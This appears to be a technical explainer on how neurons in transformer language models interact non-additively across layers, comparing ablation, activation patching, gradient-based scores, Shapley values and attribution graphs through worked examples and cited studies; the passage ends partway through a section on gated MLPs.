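# Non-additive interactions between neurons across layers, and what additive attribution scores miss

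## What it means for neurons' scores to add up

In neural network research, attribution means scoring each part of a network for its contribution to an output. To explain why a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a researcher may score every neuron in the model and name the highest-scoring ones as responsible. These scores describe the network fully only if each neuron contributes the same amount whatever the other neurons do, so that the effect of any group is the sum of its members' effects. That condition often fails. Two neurons may produce an effect only when both are active, or either may be enough, and a single score per neuron can't distinguish these cases. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, who developed a way to score pairs and larger groups, point out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero.

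### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned code for the token, and then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and a standard test case in this field, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block.

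An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of what it reads from them, and adds a linear transformation of the result to the current token's vector.

The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward network) works on one token at a time. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. A neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the token's vector and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its own output vector, scaled by that activation, to the token's vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole block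 as a sum over neurons *u*:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w_{\mathrm{in},u})\, w_{\mathrm{out},u}$$

Here *g* is the nonlinear function and the two *w*'s are the neuron's input weights and output vector.

Attention heads and neurons both add to the vector they read from. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total, the residual stream, as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. The stream is also the only route between layers, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition.

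This is why a neuron in layer 9 can depend on a neuron in layer 2. The early neuron adds its output vector to the stream, the vector is still part of the sum seven layers later, and the late neuron's dot product picks it up. How strongly depends on how well the early neuron's output vector lines up with the late neuron's input weights. Elhage and colleagues call the product of the two sets of weights a "virtual weight", since it connects the layers as if they were adjacent. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, spell out the input to a late neuron:

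$$z = \frac{\sum_s c_s \langle w, u_s\rangle}{Z} + b$$

The sum runs over every earlier neuron, every dimension of attention output and the embeddings (plus constant terms). For each source *s*, *c* is its activation and *u* is its output vector. The late neuron's input weight vector is *w*, *b* is a constant, and the normaliser *Z* is the standard deviation of the numbers in the stream. The neuron applies its nonlinear function to *z*, so although the contributions add up in the numerator, the resulting activation is not a sum of contributions.

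For a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small, the sum includes 33,792 earlier neurons. To find out how many of the sources matter, Knittel and Pfister ranked them by how much each one's term varied across text, kept the top few per cent at their real values, and replaced the rest with their averages. With 5 per cent kept, the altered input still predicted whether the neuron would be clearly active, with an AUROC above 0.9 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) in most layers of the GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Dependence between layers is therefore selective, though 5 per cent is still around two thousand sources for that last-layer neuron. Knittel and Pfister treat the figure as an upper bound and note that the test shows which sources are sufficient, not that the neuron needs them.

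*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) includes a toy circuit, invented for teaching, that gives a simple example of this dependence. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words by raising the score of "Prize". Without the head, the neuron has nothing to respond to, and without the neuron, the head's output has no effect on the answer, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit for "Prize" between them.

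### Ablation, noising and denoising

Researchers answer such questions by interfering with the network. A unit is any part they score, such as a neuron, an attention head, a whole MLP layer or a learned feature (a direction in the activations found by a separate training procedure). Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with a baseline value and seeing how the output changes.

We need a numerical measure of the model's output. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, which it then turns into probabilities. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model should complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

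That prompt is the clean input. A corrupted input is a similar prompt that calls for a different answer, for instance the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end. With two such prompts there are two directions of replacement:

- In noising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and saves the activations, then runs it on the clean input and overwrites the chosen unit with its saved, corrupted value.
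- In denoising, the researcher saves activations from the clean run and puts the chosen unit's clean value into a run on the corrupted input.

In both noising and denoising, the layers after the overwritten unit run as usual on the changed input, and the researcher measures the change in the logit difference. Researchers use noising to find units that are necessary for the behaviour and denoising to find units that restore it, and the two methods can identify different units.

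The baseline can also be independent of any particular prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. Zero ablation can also push the network into states that it never reaches on real text. The paper *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models, classifies zero ablation as off-distribution by construction.

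The choice of corrupted input determines what the scores measure. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", the experiment finds units that respond to which landmark is named. Units that detect that the sentence is in English, or that it states a fact about a place, have similar activations in both runs, so they will score near zero even if the model relies on them heavily.

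All of these experiments measure values of the same function. Let v(S) be the output measure when the units in the set S keep their clean activations and the researcher ablates all the other scored units. Then v(all units) is the measure in the clean run, and v(∅), where S is the empty set, is the measure when every scored unit is at its baseline.

### Additivity and the pairwise interaction

The units are additive if, for every set S,

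$$v(S) - v(\varnothing) = \sum_{i \in S} \big[v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)\big]$$

In words, the effect of restoring any group equals the sum of the effects of restoring its members one at a time. For two units, the amount by which this fails is the pairwise interaction:

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

The interaction I is the first unit's effect when the second is present, v(both) − v(second only), minus its effect when the second is absent, v(first only) − v(neither). If the second unit doesn't change the first unit's effect, I is zero.

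Five small cases cover most of what goes on between two neurons.

| Case | v(neither) | v(first only) | v(second only) | v(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Opposed effects | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the AND case, neither neuron has any effect alone. In the OR case, either neuron produces the full effect, and adding the second changes nothing. MacLeod and colleagues illustrate this kind of redundancy with a classifier that decides whether a sentence is in French. Replacing one word with an English one does not change the classification, because the other words are enough to determine it. In the XOR (exclusive or) case, each neuron raises the output when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present, so its effect has no fixed sign.

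In the last row, the first neuron adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, whether or not the other is present, so the pair is additive. Because their effects cancel, ablating both changes nothing, as with XOR. A zero total effect therefore doesn't show whether neurons interact. Telling the last two rows apart requires the values for each neuron alone.

With more than two units, the interaction between a pair can depend on the state of the others, so anyone reporting it has to specify which other units were clean and which were ablated. The whole set is additive exactly when every pair has zero interaction for every combination of clean and ablated states among the other units.

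The size of the interaction also depends on the baseline. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, both equal to 3 in the clean run. Under zero ablation, the output is 0 with both neurons ablated, 0 with either one ablated, and 9 with neither ablated, so the interaction is 9. If both activations average 2, the corresponding outputs under mean ablation are 4, 6, 6 and 9, and the interaction is 1. For a product, the interaction equals the first activation's difference from its baseline multiplied by the second's. MacLeod and colleagues, who use the product as their worked example, average over a distribution of replacement values instead of fixing one, but their interaction is also zero whenever the function is linear.

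Whether scores add up depends just as much on the output measure. Suppose only two tokens compete, the logit difference between the correct token and the other starts at −4, and each of two neurons adds 2 to it. The neurons' effects on the logit difference are additive, but their effects on probability are not. The correct token's probability rises from 1.8 per cent with neither neuron to 11.9 per cent with either one alone and 50 per cent with both. This is an interaction of 28 percentage points beyond the sum of their separate effects. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences partly because units add vectors to the residual stream, and a logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream.

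When units are in different layers, "keep its clean activation" can also mean two different things. The researcher can hold a late unit at its value from the clean run, or can let it recompute its activation from a stream that ablating an earlier unit has changed. Suppose an early neuron affects the output only through a late neuron that copies it, and the late neuron adds 1 to the output when it is active. If the late neuron recomputes, keeping either neuron alone yields 0 and keeping both yields 1, which is the AND row, with an interaction of +1. If the researcher holds the late neuron at its clean value, keeping it alone yields 1, keeping the early neuron alone yields 0, keeping both yields 1, and the interaction is 0. The first method includes the early neuron's effect through the late one, while the second credits the whole effect to the late neuron. Denoising the neuron in the "Nobel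 Peace" circuit uses the second method. Because the neuron's saved activation already reflects a clean head, it restores "Prize" even though the head in the corrupted run is still wrong. An attribution that spans several layers is hard to interpret unless its author says which method it uses.

### The Shapley value

If the effects do not add, a method that insists on one number per unit has to divide the joint part somehow. The best-known rule for doing so comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, recounts. In Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the value is a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a network the players are units and the payoff is v. Start with everything ablated, restore the units one by one in some order, and note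 how much v changes when unit *i* comes in. The Shapley value of *i* is the average of that change over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all *n* units, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before *i*.

Two neurons can be added in only two orders. In the AND case, each neuron contributes 0 when added first (the output stays at 0) and 1 when added second (the output goes from 0 to 1), so its Shapley value is ½. In the OR case, each neuron contributes 1 when added first and 0 when added second, so its Shapley value is again ½.

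So a researcher cannot tell from the scores (½, ½) alone which network produced them. Ablating one neuron of the AND pair removes the whole effect, while ablating one neuron of the OR pair changes nothing, though one might expect from a score of ½ that half the effect would be lost in each case. The scores match because, for two units, each Shapley value equals the unit's effect alone plus half the interaction, which is 0 + ½ for AND and 1 − ½ for OR.

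Another formula would not help, because in both cases the two neurons are interchangeable and the total is 1. Any method that gives interchangeable neurons equal scores and makes the scores add up to the total must therefore give each neuron ½. The remaining rows of the table give 1 and 1 for the sum, 1 and −1 for the opposed pair, and 0 and 0 for XOR, even though each neuron in XOR changes the output by a full unit in every context.

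Shapley values also depend on the choice of baseline. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) includes a proof that, with a baseline of zero, a neuron whose activation is already 0 gets a Shapley value of zero, because replacing 0 by 0 changes nothing. Under mean ablation, the same neuron could get a sizeable score, because replacing 0 by the neuron's mean activation can change the output.

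### Scores that sum and functions that sum

"The scores add up" can mean two different things. It can mean that the scores of all the units sum to the total effect, v(all units) − v(∅), or that the network is additive in the sense defined above, so that the scores of any subset sum to the effect of that subset.

A method can guarantee that its scores sum to the total for any network. Shapley values do so because, when units are added in any order, the successive changes in v sum to v(all units) − v(∅). A unit's Shapley value is its average change over all orders, so the Shapley values have the same sum. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) includes this among the conditions that define its scores, requiring that the total value be distributed among all neurons. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies the same idea to an image classifier, Inception-v3, with the network's accuracy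 as v and 17,216 filters as the units. Apart from estimation error, the filters' scores sum to the accuracy they jointly provide, whether or not the filters interact.

The second claim, that v is additive, is a fact about the network (together with the baseline and the output measure), and no attribution method can make it true. It is also much stronger than the claim that the scores sum to the total. For 20 units, v has 1,048,576 values, one for each subset, while an additive function is fixed by 21 numbers, v(∅) and one effect per unit. Confirming that the scores sum to the total checks only one of the million or so equations. We can check the others by using the scores to predict v for other subsets and comparing the predictions with the true values. In the sum case, the Shapley values correctly predict that the first neuron alone yields 1. They predict ½ for both AND and OR, where the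 true values are 0 for AND and 1 for OR.

The confusion is easy to make because a transformer's logits are themselves sums. The residual stream is a sum and the step from stream to logits is linear, so, ignoring the final normalisation, each logit is exactly the sum of one term per head, one per MLP layer and one for the embedding. Ferrando and colleagues derive this decomposition and show how researchers use it to score components. The decomposition holds on every input, but each term depends on what earlier layers wrote, so ablating an early unit removes its own term and can change every term after it. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the head's term is zero because it writes nothing that directly affects the logit for "Prize", but ablating the head also removes the neuron's term.

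The evidence on how far real networks depart from additivity is mixed. Ferrando and colleagues cite work by Shah and colleagues (2024), who ablated subsets of a model's components and found that a linear function with one coefficient per component predicts the outputs well. Additive scores are therefore a good approximation for some models and tasks. But a linear function can fit well over many subsets and still fail for particular groups of components. MacLeod and colleagues point to such groups in small transformers: several heads that copy the previous token, and, in the IOI task, heads that copy the right name to the output only when the heads that normally do so have stopped.

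## How common attribution methods divide a joint effect

The Shapley value takes a lot of computation, and many researchers who score neurons or heads use methods that need less. These methods handle interactions differently from one another, and two of them can give completely different results even for a network with only two units. Researchers who choose a method are therefore also choosing how to count the part of the effect that no unit produces alone.

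### Six scores and what they cost

Let f be the output measure as a function of the units' activations. Unit *i* has activation $a_i$ in the clean run and baseline value $b_i$. We assume for now that all the units are in one layer, so changing one doesn't change another.

The direct logit contribution is the cheapest score. It is the neuron's own term in the sum that makes up a logit difference, with the final normaliser *Z* held fixed:

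$$D_i = \frac{a_i\; w_{\mathrm{out},i}\cdot(u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{other}})}{Z}$$

Here $w_{\mathrm{out},i}$ is the neuron's output vector, and the two *u*'s are the vectors that convert the stream into the logits of the two competing tokens. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) gives this term for every neuron. The score omits a neuron's effects through later layers.

Single-unit activation patching noises or denoises one unit at a time. If N is the set of all scored units, noising unit *i* gives v(N) − v(N without *i*), and denoising it gives v({*i*}) − v(∅). Each unit needs its own forward pass, so patching each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons at every position of a 100-token prompt would take about 31 million passes.

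Gradient methods estimate all these changes at once. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes and gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation in the model. Gradient times activation multiplies each slope by the clean activation:

$$a_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a fast approximation to activation patching, multiplies the slope by the change that the patch would make:

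$$(a_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are. Nanda estimates that it is 30,000 times faster than activation patching for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight path from the baseline to the clean activations:

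$$(a_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\big(b + \alpha(a-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

This takes a forward and a backward pass at each of several points on the path. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) notes that the number of points doesn't grow with the number of units. Researchers have used this method to rank candidate "knowledge neurons", which supposedly hold a particular fact.

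Computing exact Shapley values for *n* units takes 2ⁿ forward passes, one to evaluate v on each subset, so in practice researchers estimate them from a sample of the orders in which units can be added.

### Two units, worked through

Two networks each have two units with clean activations of 1 and baselines of 0. The first network outputs the product x₁·x₂, which is the AND case from the earlier table. The second outputs x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, the OR case, which equals 1 if either unit is active. The total effect is 1 in both networks.

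Ablating either unit of the product x₁x₂ takes the output from 1 to 0, so each unit scores 1. The slope of the product with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 1 in the clean run, so gradient times activation also gives each unit 1. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the straight path from baseline to clean. Both activations equal α on that path, so the slope is also α and each unit scores ½. For the OR function, the slope with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 in the clean run and averages ½ along the path, so gradient times activation gives each unit 0 and integrated gradients gives each ½.

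| Score | Passes through the model | x₁·x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating one unit in the clean run | one forward per unit | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Restoring one unit in the baseline run | one forward per unit | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient × activation | one forward, one backward | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Attribution patching, slope from the clean run | two forward, one backward | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Attribution patching, slope from the corrupted run | two forward, one backward | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
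| Integrated gradients | one forward and one backward per point | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Shapley value | 2ⁿ forward if exact | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Single ablation and clean-run gradient scores give the AND pair a total of 2 for an effect of 1, and give the OR pair 0. Starting from the baseline run instead gives 0 for AND and 2 for OR. Integrated gradients scores always total 1, but like Shapley values they are the same for both networks, so they don't show that the effect was joint.

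In attribution patching, Nanda takes the slope from the corrupted run by default, which misses the AND pair entirely. He also argues that missed units are worse than false alarms in a screening tool, because researchers can check the alarms afterwards with real patching. Taking the slope in both runs detects both pairs and requires one more backward pass.

The methods disagree because they measure the slope in different places. Ancona and colleagues show that single ablation equals the activation times the average slope as that one unit moves from zero to its clean value while the others stay clean. Integrated gradients averages the slope as all the units move together, and gradient times activation uses the slope at a single point. The grouping in the table also depends on the functions being simple. For x₁²·x₂, gradient times activation gives 2 and 1, single ablation gives 1 and 1, integrated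 gradients gives ⅔ and ⅓, and the Shapley value gives ½ and ½. Neurons apply curved functions, so we should expect similar disagreements in real networks. Second-order terms can correct a gradient estimate for some of this, but they require extra computation. Slopes of opposite sign can also cancel inside a single integrated-gradients score.

Nanda compared attribution patching with real patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for individual heads and most layer outputs, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer, where the patch makes a large change and a linear estimate fails. The estimate should also be decent for single neurons, since they usually make small changes, though his comparison covered heads and layers. This agreement shows only that attribution patching reproduces the results of real patching, which also misses interactions.

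### When one unit feeds another

When scores cover units in several layers, they can count an effect twice even if every step is linear. In the earlier example, a late neuron copies an early one, both activations are 1, and the output equals the late neuron's activation. Gradient times activation gives each neuron a score of 1, because the early neuron's gradient includes its effect through the late one. The scores sum to 2, but the output is 1.

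Other scores divide the effect of the same chain differently. The direct logit contribution is 0 for the early neuron and 1 for the late one. The Shapley value is ½ for each neuron if the late neuron recomputes its activation. If the researcher holds that activation at its clean value, the Shapley values are 0 for the early neuron and 1 for the late one.

Nanda notes that in attribution patching, the scores of all the heads in layer 7 sum to that layer's score, but the scores of a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 can't be added this way. So a claim such as "these 40 neurons account for 60 per cent of the logit" needs checking whenever the neurons come from several layers, because the sum may count the same signal once for each neuron it passes through.

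### Predicting the removal of every subset

We could hope that some cleverer score per unit would predict what happens when a researcher removes any group of units. Ancona and colleagues give a precise version of this hope, stated for the input features of a network. A method satisfies what they call Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of *n* features, the scores $R_i$ predict the effect of setting those features to zero:

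$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{S=0})$$

Single ablation satisfies this for *n* = 1 by construction. Integrated gradients satisfies it when S contains all the features, because the scores then only have to sum to the total. Ancona and colleagues study these two methods, gradient times input, and two methods that pass the output score backwards layer by layer, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT. They prove that the methods satisfy the condition for every *n* only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all five give identical scores.

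Scores can correctly predict the effect of removing every subset of features from the clean input only if the features' effects are additive. This holds for any choice of scores, including Shapley values. Some methods don't need strict linearity, however. For x₁² + x₂² at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives 1 and 1, which predicts every removal correctly because the features don't interact. Gradient times input gives 2 and 2, so it fails even without an interaction.

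Ancona and colleagues tested how well summed attribution scores predict the effect of removing several features together. On several image and text models, they sampled a hundred subsets of each size per input, correlated the summed scores with the true change in output, and averaged the results over a thousand inputs per model. The correlation for single ablation fell steadily as the subsets grew. Integrated gradients did better on larger subsets, so they recommend it for effects that involve many features together, and single ablation for finding the few most important features. On one shallow network that classified film reviews, every method predicted the effects about equally well for almost every subset size. That network was close to linear, so each word contributed much the same whatever the context.

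### Fourteen methods as sharing rules

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe all these scores, and several more, in one formula. They start from a Taylor expansion of the network around the baseline, which writes the output as a sum of terms, each a product of powers of the differences $a_i - b_i$. The terms that contain only unit *i* make up its independent effect ψ(*i*). The terms that contain exactly the units in a set S make up the interaction effect J(S). Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, the part of the output that no smaller subset of S accounts for. Every method's score then has the form

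$$R_i = \sum_{j} w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_{|S|>1} w_{i,S}\,J(S)$$

and the methods differ in the weights *w*.

Their example is a classifier that recognises study rooms by computing 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three present, the output is 5. Single ablation credits the whole interaction to each object involved, so the book gets 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, which sum to 9. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, giving scores of 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔, which sum to 5. Integrated gradients splits each term in proportion to its exponents. For x₁²·x₂·x₃² the shares are ⅖, ⅕ and ⅖, while the Shapley value gives a third to each. The two methods gave the same scores in the earlier table because every exponent there was 1.

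Gradient times input doesn't fit the scheme as well. Deng and colleagues describe it as keeping only a first-order independent effect, but in their proof they expand around the input rather than the baseline. This is why the method assigns 1 to each variable in the product x₁·x₂, even though the product has no first-order terms at a baseline of zero.

The formula can also be used to check whether a unit interacts with others, with two forward passes per unit. Restoring a unit in the baseline run measures ψ(*i*) alone, while ablating it in the clean run measures ψ(*i*) plus every interaction effect that includes it. Subtracting the first measurement from the second gives the sum of the unit's interactions. A nonzero sum proves that the unit interacts with something, but a sum of zero doesn't rule out interactions, since those of opposite sign can cancel.

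Deng and colleagues judge the methods by three principles. A method should cover nearly all of the expansion, assign no share of an effect to units not involved in it, and count each effect exactly once. Integrated gradients, the Shapley value and four others satisfy all three, but single ablation violates the third. They caution that satisfying the principles doesn't make a score ideal. The principles also don't determine how to divide an interaction, because both the ⅖, ⅕, ⅖ split and the equal split satisfy them. The choice between these splits is a convention that nothing in the network determines.

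The theory's predictions had average errors below 3 per cent when compared with actual scores on a small three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. The predictions used only first- and second-order terms, and each baseline was the input with random noise added. Ablating neurons to zero in a transformer may change the activations much more than this noise did, and terms up to second order may then not be enough.

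### An impossibility theorem about local changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of scores, two inferences researchers sometimes make can be no better than guessing. One is that a positive score means turning a unit up would raise the output. The other is that a zero score means the unit doesn't matter.

The theorem covers any score that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores sum to the output minus the average output over a baseline distribution. Linear, as Bilodeau and colleagues use the word, means that when the model is a sum of one-variable functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used Shapley-based score for input features, have both properties.

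A function of one variable illustrates the result. With a single baseline point *b*, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(b). The score is therefore 0 if f climbs steeply at *x* but f(x) equals f(b), and positive if f is flat around *x* but f(x) is well above f(b). Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near *x* and any score, there is a model with both.

It follows that nobody can tell an increasing model from a decreasing one by the score alone. In their terms, any test that uses only the scores satisfies

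$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly reporting its absence. A coin flip does equally well.

The proof needs two assumptions. The baseline distribution must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, and the class of possible models must contain certain piecewise-linear functions, as the class of moderately sized ReLU networks does. The guarantee concerns the worst case over that class, so it doesn't show that scores fail on a particular trained network. To see whether they do, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether scores could indicate which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients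 performed close to chance. Plain gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

The one-variable example contains no interactions. The theorem is about curved functions and distant baselines, which is a separate problem from dividing joint effects. Like the other two papers' results, it concerns input features, but the argument carries over to the neurons of one layer if we treat the later layers as the model. It then applies to steering, in which a researcher nudges an activation up or down and expects the output to move in the direction the score's sign predicts. For sufficiently small nudges, the sign of the plain gradient does give the direction, provided the gradient isn't zero, because the gradient is the slope at that point. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a different result about the gradient, which is that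 in a small enough neighbourhood it can reliably separate models whose output is sensitive to a feature from models whose output is not.

### Attribution graphs and what they freeze

Another approach simplifies the model until its contributions add. An attribution graph is a diagram for a single prompt whose nodes are input tokens, units and output logits. Each weighted edge shows how much one node contributed to another. Researchers at Anthropic published such graphs in 2025, with learned features as the units. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses MLP neurons instead, citing an earlier result that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of learned features.

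Contributions in a transformer fail to add because attention weights and the normaliser change with the residual stream, and because neurons apply a nonlinear function. Freezing these means holding them constant at their values on the given prompt. Arora and colleagues freeze them only in the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same. They treat nonlinear functions as constant multipliers and block gradients through queries and keys, which determine where a head attends. Where the model multiplies two activations together, they halve the gradient.

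In the Llama models studied, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the residual stream. Gradient times activation would credit the whole product to each factor. The halving rule instead gives each factor half, which is the Shapley split of x₁·x₂.

Freezing the normaliser makes an even larger difference. The final normalisation divides the stream by its own size, so doubling the stream leaves the logits unchanged. Ordinary gradient-times-activation scores for the final stream therefore sum to about zero, however large the logit is. With the normaliser frozen, they sum to the logit, apart from constant terms. Arora and colleagues state that, under the full set of rules, activation times gradient summed over the residual stream at any layer equals the logit exactly.

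This additivity holds only while the frozen quantities stay fixed. A neuron that affects the answer by changing where a head attends gets no credit for that effect. Frozen multipliers also give wrong predictions for groups of neurons. Suppose a late neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both inputs at 1. Its output is 1, and the frozen multiplier is 1. If we remove either input, the frozen version correctly predicts an output of 0. If we remove both, it predicts −1, but the true output is still 0.

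A graph needs checking against interventions on the model. Arora and colleagues grouped the neurons in their graphs into clusters and steered one cluster at a time. On a prompt that asks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model still gave "Austin" a probability above 94 per cent for 22 of the 25 clusters they list. Steering a cluster labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas". They acknowledge that many of the clusters in this graph hardly affect the output. A unit's presence in the graph therefore doesn't show that the model needs it, but finding candidates this way takes little compute. Tracing 10,000 arithmetic prompts took about six hours on four GPUs.

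### Where an additive score is a fair summary

Additive scores are useful partly because there are too many combinations of neurons to read individually. One layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and so about 4.7 million pairs. If a report has to give one number per unit, the Shapley value is a good choice because it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which Deng and colleagues list as linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency. Linearity means that scores for a sum of two output measures are the sums of the separate scores. Dummy means that a unit that never changes the output gets zero, symmetry means that interchangeable units get equal scores, and efficiency means that the scores sum to the total.

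This defence holds well for accounting. Working out what share of an effect the early layers supply, compared with the late ones, requires scores that sum to the total without double counting, and Shapley values provide that for a stated baseline. The defence also holds for screening. Nanda recommends using attribution patching to pick out the top units and then patching those properly, which requires only a rough ranking, provided that it doesn't systematically miss AND or OR pairs. Finally, the defence holds where the network is close to additive over the units being scored, because the choice of score then hardly matters.

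To learn how a model behaves without one neuron, or without a group of 50, a researcher can ablate that neuron or group and measure the output, which takes one forward pass per prompt. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that, for input features, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods once someone has defined the task concretely.

Anyone who publishes additive scores can also report how close to additive the neurons' effects were. The sampling procedure of Ancona and colleagues, which correlates the summed scores of random subsets with the output change when each subset is removed, works for neurons as well as for input features. Testing a hundred random subsets of each of ten sizes would take a thousand forward passes per prompt. The correlation can still be high when small groups of neurons are redundant, since random subsets rarely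 contain all the members of such a group.

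## Where interactions between layers arise in a transformer

The residual stream is a sum, and the step from it to the logits is linear apart from the normaliser. Two units can therefore have non-additive effects on a logit difference only if a later component processes the stream nonlinearly. Four parts of a transformer do this: the nonlinear function inside each neuron, the gate that newer MLPs add to it, attention, and normalisation.

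### A late neuron with a threshold

Suppose two early neurons have activations *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1, and a late neuron computes ReLU(a + b − t), where *t* is a threshold. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The late neuron recomputes its activation whenever *a* or *b* changes.

| Threshold *t* | Neither active | One active | Both active | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
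| −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ½ | 0 | ½ | 1½ | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The late neuron computes a sum with a threshold of 0 and an AND with a threshold of 1, even with the same early neurons. ReLU is a straight line on either side of its bend, so the early neurons interact only if the bend falls strictly inside the range of their sum.

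In a real model, the effective threshold *t* varies because every other unit that writes to the stream can raise or lower the late neuron's input. If a third unit adds 1 to the input, a threshold of 1 becomes an effective threshold of 0, and the AND becomes a sum. The same pair of early neurons can therefore interact on one prompt and have additive effects on another. GPT-2 uses a smooth curve instead of ReLU, so the interaction is rarely exactly zero, but it is small when the input stays far from the bend.

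An OR takes two late neurons. If one has a threshold of 0 and raises the output, and another has a threshold of 1 and lowers it by the same amount, together they compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

which is 0 with neither early neuron active and 1 with one or both. Ablating the second late neuron turns the OR back into a sum. So the way two early neurons combine isn't a property of those two neurons, and a researcher who ablates something later in the network can change it.

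### Gated MLPs

Many newer models replace the simple neuron with a gated one, which reads the stream twice and multiplies the results. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted version and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is

$$\mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot w_{\mathrm{gate}})\,(x \cdot w_{\mathrm{in}})$$

where *x* is the normalised stream and the two *w*'s are separate input weight vectors. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU, close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones.

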